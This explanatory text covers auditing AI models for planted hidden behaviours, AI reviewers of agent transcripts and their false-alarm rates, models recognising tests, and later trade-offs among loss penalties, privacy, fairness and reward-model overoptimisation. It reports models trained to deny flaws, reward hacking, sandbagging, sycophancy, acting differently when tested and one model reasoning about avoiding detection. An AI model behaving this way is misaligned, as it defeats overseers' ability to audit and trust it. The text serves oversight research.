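*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models built for the purpose. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hard-coded answers as complete programs. They trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then combined each method with two kinds of training against confession, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

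An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
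| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator did worse with several tools than with chat alone, even though those tools produced relevant evidence. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One explanation they offer is that the investigator often didn't use the tools it had, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Another is that some tools distracted it. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it spent questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted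 behaviour.

The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For the model that hard-coded answers, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Yet for a model with a bias against AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16.

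The success rates also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, possibly because such models write out something like those documents. For models trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a fine-tuned model with a reference, found the same split, with one method achieving large gains on document-trained models and almost none on the others.

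Another approach is to train a model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one model and planted a behaviour in each. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, which makes each copy state its planted behaviour when asked. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. The lead is only one percentage point over the 58 per cent in the table.

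The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases in the rebuilt Marks model, which reported 2 without it. But the adapter's output never included the model's aim of scoring well with reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer that aim from the list of biases.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool meant to read a model's aim directly. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a sentence or two, and a second copy reconstructs the activity from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In the Marks game, an auditor without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with this tool and less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools had worked in earlier games by leading the auditor back to the planted documents, which an auditor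 of a real model may not have.

The objective scores the reconstruction but not whether the explanation is true, and the explanations sometimes include invented details about the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

### What a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means

Besides auditing a model for unknown flaws, developers need to check the records of what agents have already done, and there are far too many for people to read. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's investigation of the incident covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and cost roughly $400,000 in AI usage. METR warned that one reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

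In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI reviewers catch about 98 per cent of reward hacking. The underlying study appears to be Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which reused METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, some labelled by hand. The best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging when the threshold was set so that they flagged 5 per cent of benign transcripts.

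Whether that is good enough depends on how common misbehaviour is. Let $p$ be the share of logs that contain it, $r$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of innocent logs that it flags. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 logs with $r = 98$ per cent.

| Logs with misbehaviour | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
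|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 49,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 2% | 5% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 2% | 1% | 1,960 | 980 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 98 | 999 | 9% |

The first row resembles a test set such as MALT, where more than half of the human-reviewed transcripts show some problem behaviour. METR warns that such frequencies are not base rates. The second row is closer to ordinary work, since Zhang found severe cases of each of two kinds of misbehaviour in about 2 per cent of real coding sessions. Checking the second row's 6,860 flags at ten minutes each would take a person more than 1,100 hours. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. That ratio would result if 2 per cent of logs contained misbehaviour and the false-alarm rate were about 3 per cent.

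A lower false-alarm rate helps more than a higher catch rate, and may be achievable for narrow tasks. *hacktrace* (2026) reports that a detector trained to find programming shortcuts caught 98 per cent of them with 1 per cent false alarms. Another detector in the same comparison caught 92 per cent overall but only 71 per cent where agents could edit the tests.

*BenchShield* (2026) shows that none of these rates is a fixed property of AI reviewers. On a small sample of agent runs, a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65 per cent of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the legitimate runs, which is worse than chance. A transcript shows what the agent attempted, but a reviewer also needs the grader's source code to tell whether the attempt could have affected the score.

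Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is and unsuited to catching nearly every case. The estimate works because one can subtract the expected false alarms:

$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{r - f}$$

In the second row, the reviewer flags 6.86 per cent of the logs, and the formula correctly gives $(0.0686 - 0.05)/(0.98 - 0.05) = 2$ per cent. But the formula needs an accurate value of $f$. If the true false-alarm rate on the new logs were 6 per cent and the developer still assumed 5, the estimate would be 3 per cent, one and a half times the true figure.

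The sandbagging figures are less reliable than those for reward hacking. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed models to sabotage their work and then edited the instructions out of their written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might be subtler.

### When a model recognises the test

In every audit of this kind, auditors observe a model in one setting and draw a conclusion about its behaviour in another. The inference fails for a model that, like Fable 5.2, behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, auditors will measure a rate of 8 per cent. If a later version recognises 80 per cent, they will measure 2 per cent, even though it misbehaves just as often with users.

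Models show more and more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more such signs than before. The usual way to measure this is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, and that count can mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from AISI for two Claude models:

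| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who saw only the second row would think awareness had fallen. Anthropic used its language autoencoders to look for unspoken awareness and found signs of it in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions and 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

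Those percentages are hard to verify, because nobody knows for certain which prompts a model took to be tests. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using three families of tools they had built on the original model, but none did consistently better than chance. Donnelly and colleagues did not test the language autoencoders.

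The model reacted mainly to exam-style questions. It added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of answers on one general-knowledge test, 15 per cent in ordinary user conversations and only 5 per cent on a set of harmful requests. The tools might do better at detecting whatever a model represents when it classifies a prompt as a likely safety test.

Auditors can also make the tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Audit transcripts then looked more realistic than real interactions in 32.8 per cent of comparisons, up from 4.6 per cent. A rate of about 50 per cent would mean that the two were indistinguishable. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier audits, although a model might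 still have recognised most of the improved ones as tests.

Auditors have no simple way to correct for a model's awareness of being tested, because that awareness doesn't always make the model look better. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce this awareness, whereas in some other models lower awareness is associated with less concerning behaviour. Developers also can't rely only on records of real use, because the situations that worry them most, such as an agent having a chance to blackmail someone, are too rare in those records to study.

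### From planted flaws to unplanned ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know what an audit should find. Planting may also make a flaw easier to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a flaw that emerges from the whole of training may be more diffuse. In the Marks game, auditors had documents to discover, but a model that came to flatter people because raters liked flattery would have learned this from many thousands of ordinary-looking ratings.

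Shenoy and colleagues compared two cases in which an adapter was meant to reveal the same behaviour. When they planted the behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22 to 26 per cent of answers. When the behaviour was already in the base model, as most unplanned flaws would be, the rate was 8 to 10 per cent. The adapter still helped, since the rate was zero without it.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. The AuditBench models were specially trained to deny their behaviour, whereas the boat in CoastRunners circled in plain view. Real training can also produce concealment, as it did when Baker and colleagues penalised models for their reasoning, but not every real flaw is concealed.

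A compromise is to let the flaw develop during realistic training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that results carry over better if a test model acquires its flaw in a way the model of interest plausibly could, because the two models are then more likely to represent the flaw similarly. The reward-hacking model of MacDiarmid and colleagues is an example. The drawback is that researchers no longer choose the flaw, so they have to establish what it is before they can score an audit.

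Audits have found unintended flaws in real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic used its language autoencoders to help trace this to particular training data. The tool's output also suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, while cheating on a training task, was working out how to avoid detection. These cases show that the tools can work outside the laboratory game, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody can count the flaws the audits missed.

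The missing rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a hidden aim. If audits detect such aims 58 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.42}{0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.8} \approx 10\%$$

With the 22 per cent detection rate from AuditBench's hardest models, it falls only to 16 per cent.

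## Can the missing preferences be written into the loss?

An audit that finds nothing can leave much of an auditor's doubt in place, so it would be better to train for the missing property from the start. Hooker's slides list two kinds of remedy. A penalty adds a measure $M$ of the unwanted behaviour to the loss $L$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A constraint asks for the lowest loss among the models that keep $M$ within a limit $m$:

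$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda M(\theta) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta\; L(\theta)\ \text{ subject to }\ M(\theta) \le m$$

### Choosing the weight

Suppose the hospital has five models for detecting collapsed lungs. It measures $M$ as the share of predictions that change when someone erases the chest tube from the X-ray. The last three columns give the penalised loss for three values of $\lambda$, with the lowest in bold.

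| Model | $L$ | $M$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.160** | 0.280 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.170 | **0.230** | 0.320 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.340 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.265 | 0.275 | **0.290** |
| E | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.345 | 0.450 |

Model E is worse than B on both counts, so the hospital can discard it. The other four form the Pareto front, where no model is better than another on one count without being worse on the other. A weight below 0.13 selects A, one between 0.13 and 0.48 selects B, and a higher one selects D. No weight selects C, even though the hospital would want C if it could tolerate changes in at most 20 per cent of predictions. It can get C by setting that limit as a constraint. With a penalty, it gets either B, which breaks the limit, or D, which has a higher loss than necessary.

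Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, show that the same thing can happen with a continuous range of options. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for angles between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. But if a penalty with fixed weight $c$ replaces the limit, the sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ is always lowest at one end of the range. Any $c$ below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and any $c$ above 1 gives 0 degrees, where the cosine is largest.

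Even when a suitable weight exists, each guess at it costs a full training run. In one experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, it took seven runs to find the weight that left a network with about half its parameters. They recommend adjusting the weight during training instead. The simplest rule, with a step size $\eta$, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(M - m)\big)$$

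If $M$ is 0.30, the limit is 0.20 and $\eta$ is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.05 at that step. It falls again once the model is within the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable, because anyone can check whether a model meets it. Raising the limit is also a visible decision, whereas lowering $\lambda$ can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit properties a developer would like but does not require, and that a model that stays within a limit on its training data can exceed it on new data.

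Developers can add several terms at once. *A Unified Variational Principle for Reliable Machine Learning* (2026) combines error, robustness, fairness and interpretability in one objective with adjustable weights. Its interpretability score is a mixture of simplicity, relevance and the stability of explanations, so someone has to weigh those too.

### The other properties move

Optimizing a model for one property can change its other properties. Hooker criticises machine-learning research for "the unrealistic assumption that optimizing for one property holds all others static".

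Differential privacy limits how much each training example can influence the model, but examples of a rare kind need more influence than most to be learned. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network still recognised 97 per cent of 8s, compared with 99 per cent of 2s. A private network with $\varepsilon = 6.23$ recognised 77 per cent of 8s and 98 per cent of 2s.

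A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Early in training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. The clipping limit was 1, so a gradient of length 12 lost eleven twelfths of its length, and one of length 3 lost two thirds. Clipping without noise left accuracy on 8s at 93 per cent, so most of the damage came from combining clipping with noise. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because the private network recognised reptiles well in a set of wildlife photographs where they were fairly rare.

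*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested a suggestion from earlier work that the problem would disappear if developers tuned the training settings for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. The tests used six data sets with $\varepsilon = 5$. Before tuning, privacy lowered overall accuracy in all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups in four. Tuning narrowed the gap in three data sets but removed the effect of privacy in only one. The results also depended on the measure of performance. In one data set of law students, the accuracy gap did not grow, but the gap in another common measure did.

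Robustness can in turn reduce privacy. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tried to tell which CIFAR-10 photographs a network had trained on, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They were right 57.4 per cent of the time with an ordinary network and 75.7 per cent with an adversarially trained one. The second network withstood attacks on 96 per cent of its training images but only 47 per cent of test images, so its response to a perturbed photograph was strong evidence of whether it had trained on that photograph. It was also less accurate on unaltered test images, at 87.3 per cent instead of 95.0.

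*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) finds a similar tension for attacks that reconstruct the faces a network was trained to recognise. When a network was trained to rely on non-robust features, which people can't see, the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent, but the network became easier to fool with adversarial examples. These results are for face-recognition networks and attackers with full access to the model, and they may not carry over to language models.

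### Pruning and rare groups

Hooker's list also includes compactness. Hooker and colleagues trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA's photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training images. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent. The table shows how much each group's error rates rose relative to the unpruned networks, using the data set's own labels.

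| Group | Wrongly labelled blond | Blond hair missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +50% | +8% | +24% |
| Not male | +6% | +40% | +25% |
| Young | +3% | +34% | +21% |
| Not young | +36% | +35% | +36% |

Hooker and colleagues stress the first column, where the rate for men rose by half, from 0.9 to about 1.4 per cent. But after pruning, failures to detect blond hair rose more among people not labelled male, and total errors rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. The figures for age are stronger evidence, because errors rose more for older people overall and in both columns.

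Follow-up studies have had mixed results. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) also used CelebA and found that longer training increased accuracy and reduced bias. But in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) give a clear example of an average that hides harm. When they removed two of the 32 layers that process sound in a speech-recognition system, the share of words it got wrong fell from 21.6 to 21.1 per cent overall but rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent for Black speakers, the group it already served worst. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. On another collection of recordings, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

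Averages can hide changes in language models too. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 models compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores moved by less than 2 per cent. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the effect of quantisation also depended on the measure. Models became less fair when fairness was measured from the text they wrote, but changed only marginally when it was measured from the probabilities they gave to set answers.

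Some of this harm from pruning is avoidable. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term based on pairs of inputs to the formula used to choose which weights to prune. Across nine language models, this improved fairness scores without reducing accuracy on other tasks. So the harm from ordinary pruning is partly due to a formula that doesn't specify which answers to preserve.

### When the new term becomes the target

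Any term added to the loss has to be something a computer can calculate, so it is a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it. One defence against face reconstruction adds a penalty for statistical dependence between the training images and the network's internal activity. A network that carries less information about its inputs should reveal less. Torp and colleagues found that, at its usual setting, the defence didn't reduce this dependence. When they changed the weight on the penalty, the measured dependence fell from about 74 to 2 in the first layer they examined, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent.

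Some defences against adversarial examples block common attacks without making the network robust. Attackers usually find harmful changes to an input by following the gradient. If a defence rounds inputs to coarse steps, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. A slightly larger change in the right direction may still fool the network. Athalye and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Attacks designed for the specific defence could get around this.

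The same paper described warning signs of such defences, and other researchers began to treat a checklist of five signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the checklist doesn't cover every case, so it is also a proxy.

The same mistake has recurred in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) re-tested defences against face reconstruction after making simple changes to the standard attack. On one set of faces, measured leakage was 1.16 to 6.59 times higher than before. The largest increases were among the defences with the best reported privacy, and leakage for one of them rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent. Measured leakage also depended on the scoring model. For one adversarially trained network,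 the usual scoring model matched 43.0 per cent of the reconstructed faces to the right person, and a second matched 90.1 per cent of the same images.

Explanations are open to the same problem. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, explain a prediction by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike any real record. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that based its decisions about real people on race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial input. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless rule instead of race. A developer who rewarded acceptable-looking explanations would have no reason to prefer a classifier that used the harmless rule for everyone. Similarly, penalising undesirable written reasoning can hide that reasoning without removing its cause.

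### Asking people to score the spirit

People can often recognise a violation of an objective's spirit without being able to write a formula for it. Anyone watching the boat in CoastRunners could tell that it wasn't racing. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model $r$ to predict the choice. The usual loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

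$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}}$$

If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model predicts that choice with a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

Training a language model on the reward model's score brings human judgement into the objective, but the score is limited by what the judges can see and how well the reward model predicts their judgements. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it.

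Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens under heavier optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its ratings. As they optimised answers against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed

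$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and is back to zero at $d = 5$. Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

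In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered its users. According to the company, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users in early trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The ratings were real human judgements, but a quick rating of one answer measures whether it pleased someone, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it had helped.

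### Change the data or change the design?

Some researchers would leave the loss alone and improve the data. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He argued that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, says this view is popular among AI researchers.

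Hooker disputes this in a 2021 essay. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument, fixing the data requires knowing in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and having complete, reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have either. In the slides' example, a developer can balance an English text by swapping "man" for "woman", but in Portuguese the articles and adjectives have to change too, so each language needs its own work. Even if a developer removes an attribute such as sex, other attributes may stand in for it.

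Sometimes the data contain no mistake to fix. Stinson recounts that Toronto-area school boards put children into online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, but the boards could have avoided the unfairness by assigning places at random.

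The experiments on privacy and pruning support Hooker's main point, since they kept the data fixed and changed only the training method or the number of weights. But they also support part of LeCun's point, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov created the weakness by removing 8s. A developer who knew that 8s were the problem could collect more of them, but that might not be enough. Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that privacy can harm even a group with more examples than the others, if its data are more complex and produce larger gradients.

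Hooker treats harm as a product of data and design together, and argues that changing the design can take less work than collecting comprehensive data. For the pneumonia networks, balancing the two hospital systems worked well because Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each X-ray came from. Without such labels, a developer can still train for longer, prune less or loosen the privacy guarantee, and check whether the rare cases improve.

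### Choosing after training

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss, train many models and choose among those with equal accuracy. The developer then doesn't need to find a weight for the missing preference in the loss, and can select for properties that gradient descent can't optimise. For example, a radiologist could inspect the candidates.

The copy that scores best on a test will usually look better than it is. Suppose the hospital tests 20 equally accurate copies on 100 X-rays each, and every copy has a true rate of 10 per cent for changing its answer when someone erases the tube. By chance alone, the best copy will change only about 5 of its 100 answers. The hospital therefore needs to test its chosen copy again on fresh X-rays.

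Choosing also works only if the candidates differ in the property. Hsu and colleagues studied ten image models that shared the same fixed early layers. Adversarial images made for one model mostly failed against the others, so a defender could gain by switching between them. But all ten revealed nearly the same amount about their training data, so choosing among them would have done little for privacy. Demelius and colleagues found that their private networks with similar accuracy also had similar gaps between groups, and concluded that choosing for fairness as well as accuracy would have gained little.
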